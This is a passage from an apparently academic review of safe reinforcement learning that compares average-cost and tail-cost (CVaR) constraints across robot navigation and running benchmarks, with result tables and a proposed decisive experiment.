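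Every final policy went through the test described earlier, with 100 episodes, mean actions, a budget of 25 and CVaR over the worst ten episodes.

### Five average-cost methods in navigation

The five methods were SAC-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, FOCOPS and TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to TRPO, a predecessor of PPO. Each run lasted one million training steps. The last column of the table, derived from the mean and the CVaR, gives the average cost of the 90% of episodes outside the tail.

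| Method | Task | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR | Mean of the other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 58 |
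| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 49 |

CVaR is 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, so no row is tail-safe. But eight of the nine rows also exceed the budget on average. The three methods with high returns on PointGoal1 have mean costs of 47 to 52, and their mean costs are still at least 40 when the worst tenth of episodes is excluded. A benchmark table with only mean costs would already show that these policies are unsafe.

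Only CPO fits the study's title, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. Its mean cost of 19 is within budget, but its worst ten episodes average 139 and account for nearly three quarters of its total cost. Its return is about a ninth of that of the three best methods. In SAC-Lagrangian's single run on PointGoal2, cost is similarly low in most episodes and very high in a few, and there is no return.

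The mean costs suggest that most of these methods had not yet learned policies that meet their own limits. Ray and colleagues trained the same kind of robot for ten million steps, ten times as long. The table therefore doesn't show the tail costs of an average-cost method that both does the task and meets its average limit.

### Four stricter constraints

Tetteh and Fleming then collected 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1, each with a single seed. The runs fall into four families:

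- Thirteen runs used a critic that predicts the worst violation still to come. Its training target is the larger of the current violation, 0 or 1, and the discounted prediction for the next step. Some of these runs copied RESPO's rule of pursuing reward only in states from which the robot can stay safe.
- Four runs followed Sauté RL, with a penalty in place of the reward once the budget was gone.
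- Twelve runs kept SAC-Lagrangian's ordinary cost critic but set the multiplier from the tail of the ten most recent training episodes.
- Nine runs used a critic with 32 quantiles and penalised the average of the highest ones, while the multiplier again followed the measured tail.

In all four families, return fell towards zero as the penalty grew, while CVaR on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. In the families with a multiplier, only runs with a multiplier close to zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far over budget. On PointButton1, where only the last two families ran, return stayed near zero and CVaR was between 200 and 420.

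The heavily penalised policies did worse than a robot that never moves. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) points out that the robot starts each episode in a safe area, so it can avoid all cost by staying put. The hazards on PointGoal1 don't move, so a motionless robot has a CVaR of zero and a return of about zero. The penalised policies had roughly the same return but a CVaR above 130. Because they lost reward without becoming safe, they don't show how much reward a policy must give up to bring its tail cost within budget.

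Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards lie where a robot has to pass, so a penalty strong enough to deter violations also deters progress. That could explain the lost return, but not why robots that make no progress still accumulate large costs. Those costs could come from errors in the cost critics or from using mean actions in the test, which can leave a robot stuck in a hazard. The experiments don't separate these causes.

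The third family also had a very noisy signal. With ten episodes and α = 0.1, the measured CVaR is the cost of the worst episode. For the 90/10 policy from the first section, 35% of ten-episode windows contain no bad episode and give a CVaR of zero, while the rest give 100. A multiplier that follows this signal depends heavily on which layouts came up recently.

### OQ-SAC

For the comparison between task types, Tetteh and Fleming adapted ORAC into optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC, or OQ-SAC. The policy minimises the same loss as in WCSAC, but uses the average prediction of three reward critics and the average tail cost from three cost critics. Each cost critic predicts 16 quantiles of future cost and takes the mean of the top four as its tail cost. This gives a tail fraction of 0.25, looser than the 0.1 used in the test. While collecting experience, the algorithm shifts each action by a small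 fixed amount towards higher optimistic reward and lower optimistic tail cost, much as ORAC does. A quarter of each batch for training the critics comes from the tenth of stored steps with the highest cost.

OQ-SAC differs most from ORAC in how it sets the multiplier λ. ORAC adjusts λ during training, while OQ-SAC fixes it at a value chosen for each task, between 20 and 30 for running and between 0.06 and 0.15 for navigation. OQ-SAC's training therefore doesn't use the budget of 25. If a policy goes over budget, λ stays the same, and the designer has to choose a new value and train again. The two main baselines, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, adjust λ automatically, so OQ-SAC had the advantage of a λ chosen for each task.

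### Running tasks

The comparison on running tasks also includes WCSAC. Each cell shows return and CVaR, averaged over three seeds (five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d). Results in bold were tail-safe on every seed.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | **2,868 / 0** | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 | **2,756 / 0** |
| Ant | **2,656 / 0.9** | **2,909 / 6.1** | 171 / 15 | **−683 / 4.5** |
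| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | **1,273 / 6.8** | 551 / 54 | 481 / 34.3 |
| Hopper | **877 / 1.0** | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 | 1,016 / 179.8 |

HalfCheetah is the clearest success. OQ-SAC had no cost in any test episode, and its return was 9% below that of PPO-Lagrangian, which exceeded the speed limit for an average of 548 steps per episode. OQ-SAC also trained for half as many steps. Tetteh and Fleming tried seven values of λ on this task, and several gave tail-safe policies with returns near 2,900.

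The speed limit helps explain this. If reward is roughly proportional to speed, slowing HalfCheetah from 3.3, just above the limit, to 3.1, just below it, loses about 6% of the reward and removes the entire cost. A robot that has to steer around hazards can't become safe with such a small loss of reward.

SAC-Lagrangian limits only average cost, but on Ant it was tail-safe with a higher return than OQ-SAC. It was also tail-safe on all three Walker2d seeds, while OQ-SAC failed on one of five. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, OQ-SAC remained tail-safe with either its tail penalty or its optimistic exploration removed.

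OQ-SAC's Hopper policies were tail-safe, but they are poor evidence that tail safety is compatible with good performance. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) lists Hopper's reward weights as 1 for staying upright and 1 for forward speed, with a small penalty for effort. A Hopper that only stands for 1,000 steps therefore earns about 1,000, and one that also moves just below its speed threshold of 0.74 earns about 1,740. OQ-SAC averaged 877, so its robots probably fell early in many episodes, which also keeps the cost low.

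WCSAC's results are also hard to interpret. Tetteh and Fleming used the Gaussian critic at α = 0.1 and fixed the multiplier at 5 on every task, a quarter to a sixth of OQ-SAC's values. The original method raises its multiplier whenever the predicted tail cost is over budget, which this version could not do. A penalty that was too weak might explain the CVaR of 179.8 on Hopper, but not the return of −683 on Ant, since a weaker penalty should leave the robot freer to earn reward. Keswani and colleagues ran the quantile version and obtained a return of 2,846 on Ant at a mean cost of 10.6. The re-test therefore shows that one simplified form of WCSAC is unreliable on running tasks, but it is little evidence about the full method.

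### Navigation tasks

In navigation, each cell gives return, mean cost and CVaR over three seeds.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 / 58 / 358 | −0.2 / 55 / 475 | 5.5 / 90 / 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 / 99 / 397 | −2.6 / 45 / 245 | 7.0 / 71 / 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 / 88 / 468 | −0.3 / 49 / 331 | 4.0 / 143 / 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 / 20 / 204 | 0.0 / 8 / 76 | 0.6 / 49 / 396 |

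No method kept tail cost within the limit on any of the four tasks, and no average return exceeded 7. Ten of the twelve results also exceeded the limit on average cost. The other two, both on PointPush1, met that limit but had heavy tails and returns of about zero. Here, as with CPO on PointGoal1, the only policies with a safe average cost and an unsafe tail cost were ones that hardly did the task.

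OQ-SAC had the heaviest tail of the three methods on both Button tasks, even though it is the only one that penalises the tail. In the episodes that Tetteh and Fleming traced step by step, its worst navigation runs collected violations over long stretches, which looks more like a robot staying in danger than one briefly clipping the edge of a hazard. A larger λ might have helped, but they report only one value for each Button task, compared with seven for HalfCheetah. The navigation results therefore show that OQ-SAC failed only at the settings reported.

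### Are safe, high-return episodes the explanation?

Tetteh and Fleming propose that tail cost is controllable when a policy often produces episodes that are both within budget and high in return. They ran 200 further episodes with selected OQ-SAC policies. All the HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of the Walker2d episodes were within budget, with median returns of 2,931 and 2,962. On PointGoal2, the episodes within budget had returns near zero. On PointButton1, some episodes within budget had high returns, but only 7% of all episodes were within budget.

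Part of this pattern follows from the definition of tail safety. If ten or more of 100 test episodes have costs over 25, the worst ten must average over 25, so a tail-safe policy has at least 91 safe episodes. If its average return is also high, those 91 episodes must supply nearly all of it, unless the other nine have extremely high returns. Policies that achieve both aims will therefore have many safe, high-return episodes, regardless of why they succeeded.

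The proposal would be more useful as a forecast. For a policy whose tail is still too heavy, a designer could check whether the safe episodes earn as much reward as the unsafe ones. If they do, making the policy safe may sacrifice little reward. Tetteh and Fleming also suggest looking at the shape of the cost distribution, based on one SAC-Lagrangian policy from each kind of task. On HalfCheetah the costs formed two separate groups, with 85 of 200 episodes above 250. On PointButton1 they were spread out, with only six above 250. But a speed limit tends to produce two groups anyway, because a steady runner breaks it at nearly every step or not at all. The shape may therefore indicate the kind of task without adding any information about how hard the tail is to control.

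### Changing the number of hazards

In a second experiment, Tetteh and Fleming trained OQ-SAC on a single task, PointGoal1, and varied the number of hazards. They ran one seed for each number and kept λ at 0.06. The fifth column is derived from the three before it.

| Hazards | Return | Safe episodes | Return when safe | Return when over budget | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 27 | 40.9 |
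| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | about 0 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 27 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 26 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 10 | 397.2 |

As the number of hazards rises from one to four to eight, return hardly changes while the cost tail grows steadily heavier. In all three runs, safe episodes earned as much as those over budget. This doesn't prove that the robot could have stayed safe in every layout at the same return, because the safe episodes may have had easier layouts. With sixteen hazards, however, episodes over budget earned about twice as much as safe ones.

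The run with two hazards breaks the trend. It has the highest share of safe episodes, 94%, but its CVaR is 116.2 because the other six episodes had costs of about 180 each. Its safe episodes earned no return, so it doesn't contradict the idea that safety and return must come together. The same method earned a return of about 27 with one hazard and with four, so two hazards can hardly have made the task impossible, and the training run probably failed. Each setting had only one seed, so the collapse at sixteen hazards could be another failed run.

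None of the five policies is tail-safe, so the experiment does not show a change from a controllable tail to an uncontrollable one. The run with one hazard was close to tail-safe. Exactly ten of its episodes exceeded the budget, with an average cost of 40.9, and a heavier penalty might have brought the tail within budget. A robot that earns 27 in 1,000 steps gains 0.027 per step, so at λ = 0.06 the penalty for a violating step cancels the reward from about two steps. On HalfCheetah, with λ = 25 and a reward of about 2.9 per step, the penalty cancels the reward from nearly nine steps. Testing whether the tail is controllable at each hazard count would require varying λ as well.

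### Evidence from other methods

Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that their experiments confound tail controllability with task type. All the tasks with a controllable tail involve running under a speed limit, and all the others involve steering among scattered hazards. The other evidence on their navigation finding comes from studies with different set-ups.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, include a different kind of navigation task. They trained eleven methods on five seeds for 20 million steps, twenty times as long as Tetteh and Fleming, and aimed for zero cost. Their method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve 75% of the largest cost reduction possible in one small step, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. They report the mean cost and the share of episodes without any cost, which together bound the tail cost. On PointGoal2, for example, 32% of SB-TRPO's episodes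 had some cost and the overall mean was 18, so the episodes with cost averaged about 56. CVaR at α = 0.1, the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes, must therefore be at least 56, and it can be at most ten times the overall mean, or 180.

| Task | Return | Mean cost | Episodes without cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 860 | 0.0003 | 100% | below 0.01 |
| Swimmer | 49 | 0.87 | 98% | at most 8.7 |
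| CarCircle2 | 7.5 | 0.28 | 99% | at most 2.8 |
| PointPush2 | 0.43 | 8.0 | 79% | at least 38 |
| CarPush2 | 0.53 | 14 | 71% | at least 48 |
| PointGoal2 | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | at least 56 |
| CarGoal2 | 2.1 | 18 | 66% | at least 53 |

By the same calculation, each of the other ten methods has a CVaR above 60 on the two Goal tasks. Longer training therefore did not bring tail cost within budget where layouts change and hazards are dense, which supports Tetteh and Fleming's finding. These figures come from training episodes, in which the robots were still exploring, so the finished policies may be somewhat safer.

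On CarCircle2, a navigation task, SB-TRPO's tail cost is well within a budget of 25 and its return is a little over half the highest in the comparison, so navigation alone does not prevent a method from meeting the budget. The dangerous region in a Circle task stays in the same place, as in the Circle results of the previous section. Dividing tasks by whether their dangers are fixed or changing fits the evidence better than dividing them into running and navigation.

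Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to rare cost signals and noisy estimates from limited samples, which affect all the methods. If they are right, the hard tasks may have safe, high-reward policies that the methods fail to learn, and an agent that learns more from its experience should do better.

Huang and colleagues report that their method, SafeDreamer, matched the reward of DreamerV3, a similar learner without a safety limit, on PointGoal1 and PointPush1, at nearly zero cost. SafeDreamer learns a model that predicts the observations, reward and cost that follow each action. One version uses the model to simulate many 15-step action sequences, discards those with too much predicted cost, and favours the most rewarding of the rest. Another version uses a Lagrange multiplier to train a policy on simulated experience. On PointPush1, where all three of Tetteh and Fleming's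 methods had returns near zero, the best strategy was to wedge the robot's front into a gap in the box and push.

This is the most direct challenge to the idea that tail control fails on standard navigation tasks, though it doesn't measure the tail. A mean cost below 2.5 would guarantee a tail-safe result on the tested episodes. But each of the five runs had only ten test episodes, and an accident that happens in 1% of episodes has about a 60% chance of not appearing in a sample of 50. The robot also had different inputs, mainly images from front and rear cameras.

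In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, ORAC achieved a return of 32.8 on an altered PointGoal1 with CVaR at α = 0.25 exactly on the budget of 10, which is another partial counter-example. The altered task has a longer simulation step, among other changes. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* uses a step 2.5 times the standard length to speed up learning. If ORAC's step was the same length, its 400-step episodes cover as much simulated time as 1,000 standard steps, and its budget of 10 is as strict as the usual 25. Its five million training steps would then cover 12.5 times as much simulated time as Tetteh and Fleming's one million. When CVaR is 10 at α = 0.25, it could be as high as 25 at α = 0.1, so ORAC's policy may not be tail-safe by Tetteh and Fleming's test.

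*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) uses a safety filter instead of relying on the policy to choose safe actions. The filter checks every action the policy proposes. In the stricter of two versions, it simulates the action followed by a learned emergency manoeuvre, and allows the action only if the car can still come to a safe stop. On a Goal task with the Car robot, this filter allowed no violations on any of five seeds, even during training. Return matched that of ordinary SAC, which had no filter and ended an episode at the first violation.

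One reason is that, by their theorem, training with a filter can reach the same return as the best policy that never fails, provided the filter intervenes only when an action would lead to a state from which the robot could no longer be guaranteed to avoid failure. That return can still be lower than an unrestricted robot's. The experiment was also easier than the standard task, because the goal, the walls and the four pillars stayed in the same place and only the robot's starting position changed. The filter could also look ahead in the simulator itself, which none of Tetteh and Fleming's methods could do.

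## Would a lower limit on average cost do as well?

Most comparisons so far give a tail method and an average-cost method the same budget. CVaR is never below the mean, so the same budget is a stricter limit for the tail method. If that method works as intended, it will usually have lower costs, whether or not aiming at the tail has any benefit in itself. A designer could also get lower costs by reducing the average limit, say from 25 to 10. An experiment can show that the tail criterion is responsible for an improvement only if it compares that criterion with an average limit low enough to give the same tail cost.

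The difference in strictness appears in the Lagrange multiplier. Keswani and colleagues prove that an update based on CVaR never leaves the multiplier lower than a mean-based update would. The 90/10 policy has a mean of 10 and a CVaR of 100. With a budget of 25 and a step size of 0.01, the mean-based update lowers the multiplier by 0.15, while the CVaR-based update raises it by 0.75. But a mean-based update with a limit of 2.5 and a step size of 0.1 also raises it by 0.75.

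The two updates match because all of this policy's cost falls in the worst tenth of episodes. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is therefore ten times its mean cost, and a CVaR limit of 25 is equivalent to an average limit of 2.5. When every episode has the same cost, CVaR equals the mean, so the equivalent average limit is 25. In general, the equivalent average limit is 25 divided by the ratio of CVaR to mean cost.

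Tetteh and Fleming report this ratio for OQ-SAC and SAC-Lagrangian. On the four navigation tasks it ranges from 4.0 to about 10, so an average cost of roughly 2.5 to 6 would bring the tails within budget if the distributions kept their shape. For SAC-Lagrangian the ratio is 1.9 on HalfCheetah and 1.4 on Hopper, so average costs of about 13 and 18 would be low enough under the same assumption. An average of 2.5 is always low enough, as the first section showed, but it may exclude good policies.

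### A case that no average limit can reproduce

Suppose a robot has three policies to choose from.

| Policy | Cost per episode | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 0 in 90%, 100 in 10% | 12 | 10 | 100 |
| C | always 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A CVaR limit of 25 excludes B and selects A, which has a higher return than C. An average limit of 10 or more selects B, because B has the highest return. An average limit below 10 leaves only C. No average limit selects A, because B has both a higher return and a lower mean cost. Adjusting the multiplier λ doesn't help either. Return minus λ times mean cost is 10 − 20λ for A and 12 − 10λ for B, so B scores higher for every λ ≥ 0.

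The conclusion is the same if the robot can pick a policy at random before each episode. Under an average limit m below 10, the best mixture uses B in m/10 of episodes and C in the rest, for a return of 4 + 0.8m. The CVaR of this mixture is 10m, so it is within 25 only if m is at most 2.5, which gives a return of at most 6. Under the CVaR limit, the best mixture uses A in 15 out of 16 episodes and B in the other one, for a return of about 10.1.

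A lower average limit would work if A's cost were lower. If it were always 7, A would be the best choice under an average limit of 7, since the best mixture of B and C at that limit has a return of only 9.6. In general, an average limit can replace the tail limit if the best tail-safe policy also has the highest return of any policy with the same mean cost.

McCarthy and colleagues' GuardedMaze contains both situations. When a guard appears in 15% of episodes, an average limit of 4, which is the cost of the long path, would rule out always taking the short path. When a guard appears in 10% of episodes, the short path is quicker and has a lower average cost, so no average limit gives the agent a reason to prefer the long path. ORAC still found the long path on most seeds, though WCSAC usually did not. This is the clearest experimental case of a tail limit achieving something that a lower average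 limit could not, although the maze was designed to distinguish the two kinds of limit.

The same problem arises for limits on the probability of a violation. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) supports limiting that probability directly, with a theorem and numerical experiments, and claims that this gives a better trade-off between reward and safety than limiting cumulative cost. An average limit can still guarantee the probability limit, but with discounted costs it may have to be extremely low. Mestres and colleagues show that the probability of ever being unsafe stays at or below δ if the discounted average number of unsafe steps is at or below δγᵀ, where γ is the discount factor and T is the last step. The limit includes γᵀ because that is the weight given to a violation at the last step. With 1,000-step episodes and γ = 0.99, γᵀ is about 0.00004,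 so guaranteeing a 1% probability limit this way requires a discounted average below one in a million.

### Training on a lower average target

Tetteh and Fleming tested the lower limit on two running tasks. They trained SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian with average-cost targets of 25, 10 and 5, using one seed, and checked whether the CVaR at α = 0.1 was within 25. For each method and task, they report the tail-safe policy with the highest return. The table compares these policies with OQ-SAC and a version of OQ-SAC that penalises mean cost, each run with three seeds. Each cell gives the return of a tail-safe policy or set of policies.

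| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | OQ-SAC, mean-cost version | OQ-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,693 (target 10) | none tail-safe | 2,948 | 2,868 |
| Hopper | 1,000 (target 5) | 1,319 (target 5) | 1,246 | 877 |

On Hopper, both average-cost methods were tail-safe and had higher returns than OQ-SAC. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian's return was 41% lower than OQ-SAC's, but the lower target can't be the reason. OQ-SAC's policies had no cost in the test, so they would have met a target of 10 too. A better-trained SAC-Lagrangian policy could therefore have matched OQ-SAC's return at that target.

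PPO-Lagrangian's failure on HalfCheetah probably also reflects poor enforcement, since its cost was already far over the ordinary target of 25. Lowering the target strengthens the penalty on cost, but it doesn't ensure that the method meets the new target.

One seed is very little evidence. In the main comparison, SAC-Lagrangian's return on HalfCheetah had a standard deviation of 2,757 around a mean of 3,255, so another seed could have given a very different result. Tetteh and Fleming also chose the best of three targets using the same test they used for the reported figures, which favours the average-cost methods. But they did not try a target of 2.5, the only one that would guarantee tail safety if the method met it.

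The more important gap is that they tried lower targets only on running tasks, where running just below the speed limit satisfies both the average and tail limits. In navigation, the two limits could lead to different policies, since a robot might cut its average cost and still fail badly in a few layouts. Chemingui and colleagues varied the cost limit on PointGoal1 (10, 25 and 40) and found that return rose as they relaxed the limit. But they did this for SteinGate, so their results don't show how an average-cost method would compare.

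### Removing the tail penalty from OQ-SAC

The mean-cost version of OQ-SAC is a more controlled test because it changes only the policy's penalty, which uses the average of all the predicted cost quantiles instead of the highest four. The optimistic exploration, the extra sampling of costly steps and the fixed multiplier stay the same.

This version was tail-safe on every seed of both running tasks, with a CVaR of zero on HalfCheetah and 0.5 on Hopper. Its penalty was also weaker, because the average of all the quantiles can't exceed the average of the top four, and Tetteh and Fleming did not raise the multiplier to compensate. The tail penalty was therefore not needed for tail safety on these tasks.

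The returns don't show that penalising the mean is better. On HalfCheetah, the mean-cost version trained for a million steps and the full method for half a million. On Hopper, where the training lengths match, the mean-cost version's advantage of 369 is smaller than one standard error of the difference. Tetteh and Fleming also did not run the mean-cost version on navigation tasks and never removed the tail penalty and the optimistic exploration together. Every version kept the quantile critics, which are a usual part of tail methods.

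### The critic and the criterion

A quantile critic can improve safety even when the method uses it only to predict the mean. Yang and colleagues (2022) trained both critics at α = 1, where the limit applies to average cost, so this effect can be separated from the effect of the tail limit.

On PointGoal1, replacing the scalar critic with a quantile critic at α = 1 lowered mean cost from 40.39 to 23.41 and return from 23.08 to 15.46. Keeping that critic and tightening the criterion to α = 0.5 lowered mean cost only a little further, to 20.80. The change of critic therefore accounts for 87% of the total reduction in mean cost. On CarButton1, it accounts for 84%, lowering mean cost from 65.03 to 24.02 and return from 11.45 to 1.40 without any tail limit.

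The quantile critic helped the method meet the limit of 25, which the scalar version had missed, without making that limit stricter. The scalar version had a higher return, but some of it came from costs above the limit. Yang and colleagues suggest that learning quantiles may improve exploration and prevent overfitting, but they did not test either explanation. The two critics also have different network designs and training losses, so predicting a distribution may not be the only relevant difference.

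How much of the reduction in tail cost comes from the critic and how much from the criterion depends on which is changed first. Together, the two changes lowered the reported CVaR at α = 0.5 on PointGoal1 from 61.19 to 22.60. The criterion accounts for 16% of that reduction if the critic is changed first, and 59% if the criterion is changed first. The doubts about these CVaR figures make the split even less certain. A direct test would train the quantile critic at α = 1 with a limit of about 20. If the ratio of tail to mean cost stayed the same, the tail cost would roughly match what the method reached at α = 0.5, which would allow a comparison of the two returns.

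The benefit of a distributional critic also depends on the rest of the algorithm. Kim and colleagues separately tested the components of their method SDAC, which include distributional critics and a change to how the method evaluates actions, on a Point Goal task. With the critics but not the change, reward was similar to the full method's, but cost settled above the limit. With only the change, cost fell quickly, but reward was the lowest of the versions tested. The distributional critics therefore mainly improved reward in SDAC, whereas the quantile critic in WCSAC mainly lowered cost.

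Kim and colleagues also trained SDAC and WCSAC at α = 1 and α = 0.25 with the same cost threshold. WCSAC's cost hardly changed with α, which suggests that its tail criterion had little effect in their experiments. They attribute this to WCSAC averaging a tail estimate over many states instead of limiting the tail of episode cost. At α = 1, SDAC's cost was close to the threshold on three of the four tasks. At α = 0.25, SDAC met the constraint on all four tasks, with fewer violations.

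However, that comparison favours the stricter setting. An average-cost method that works exactly as intended has a mean cost at the threshold, so if its costs are spread symmetrically around the mean, half of its episodes exceed the threshold. At α = 0.25, SDAC requires the mean cost plus 1.27 standard deviations to stay within the threshold. If the standard deviation didn't change, this would be the same as lowering the average-cost limit by 1.27 standard deviations. The violation counts alone don't show whether SDAC also reduced the spread.

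### Comparisons at equal return or equal tail cost

A few published results allow a rough comparison between policies with similar return or similar tail cost. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) report the largest set in *BCPPO*. They trained seven methods on five tasks with five seeds each, for a million steps per run. They replaced the benchmark's safety cost with a small penalty for large actions plus an occasional spike when the robot's sensor readings become extreme. Their tail measure is CVaR at α = 0.05, which with 20 test episodes per policy is the cost of the worst episode.

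BCPPO limits average cost and penalizes actions on which its five cost critics disagree. In this study, CPPO is a version of PPO that gives extra weight to the sampled episodes with the highest costs. The WCSAC version uses the Gaussian critic. The table shows two groups of policies, and those within each group have similar returns or similar tail costs. Costs are per step.

| Task and method | Return | Mean cost | Tail cost |
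|---|---|---|---|
| Goal1, PPO-Lagrangian | 18.75 | 1.461 | 2.013 |
| Goal1, BCPPO | 17.37 | 0.123 | 0.173 |
| Goal1, CPPO | 17.10 | 0.021 | 0.053 |
| Hopper, CPO | 2,341 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Hopper, WCSAC | 3,129 | 0.010 | 0.016 |

On Goal1, CPPO's return was 9% below PPO-Lagrangian's, while its tail cost was 38 times lower and its mean cost 70 times lower. Because the mean fell even more than the tail, this result isn't strong evidence for targeting the tail. BCPPO, which has no tail criterion, also had a much lighter tail than PPO-Lagrangian at a similar return. On Button1 and Push1, BCPPO had a slightly lighter tail and a higher return than CPPO, though the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

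Differences in implementation may explain much of this. Hou and colleagues wrote BCPPO, CPPO and a third PPO method themselves, and took PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and FOCOPS from the OmniSafe library. On Hopper, their own methods had returns of 533 to 773, while the library methods had returns of 2,341 to 3,498. On Ant, BCPPO's multiplier was above zero in only 0.1% of the logged updates, so training optimized only reward almost all the time, yet BCPPO's return was a third of PPO-Lagrangian's. The safety criterion alone is unlikely to explain such gaps. Because the cost includes a penalty for large actions, an agent that learns to move more slowly may also have a lower cost.

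On Hopper, WCSAC and CPO had nearly equal tail costs, and WCSAC's return was 34% higher. But returns varied so much between seeds that this gap is only about 1.2 standard errors, and the two algorithms differ in almost everything else as well as the limit. On Ant, the same WCSAC implementation had a negative return and the heaviest tail of all seven methods.

Hou and colleagues also found that 18 of the 175 final policies met the average limit but failed the tail limit. The other 157 either met both limits or failed both, because a policy that meets the tail limit always meets the average limit. With only 20 episodes per test, the tests may have missed rare failures in some of those 157 policies. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retune the methods or vary the budgets, so their results don't show what a lower average limit would have achieved.

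### A comparison that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would compare two versions of one algorithm, with the same quantile critics, exploration, multiplier rule and training length. One version would limit mean cost and the other CVaR at α = 0.1. Each would train under several limits, for example average limits of 25, 15, 10, 5 and 2.5 and a similar range of CVaR limits. Plotting return against measured tail cost would give a curve for each version. At any tail cost that both versions reach, the better criterion is the one with the higher return.

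A third version, which sets the multiplier from the measured CVaR but lets the policy respond only to mean cost, would help explain any difference. The tail would then determine how heavily the method penalises cost overall, but not which costs it penalises most. If this version did as well as the full tail method, the benefit would come from choosing a suitable average limit automatically rather than from targeting the worst costs. One of the four families that Tetteh and Fleming tried on PointGoal1 and PointButton1 worked this way and failed, but so did the family with a tail penalty in the policy, so their results don't distinguish the two explanations.

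The experiment should include a running task, where the curves will probably coincide, and a Goal task with changing layouts, where the answer is uncertain. GuardedMaze with a guard in 10% of episodes would serve as a check, because a working tail method has to beat every average limit there. The final tests would need many more than 100 episodes, and the experimenters should choose the limits on separate episodes so that no version wins because of a lucky test result. Training the three versions with five limits and ten seeds takes 150 runs per task, fewer than Hou and colleagues carried out in total.

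Even if the curves coincided on the Goal task, the tail limit would have a practical advantage. A designer who wants a CVaR of 25 doesn't know beforehand whether the right average limit is 18 or 2.5, and finding out takes several training runs. A tail method that reliably met its limit could reach the target in one run.
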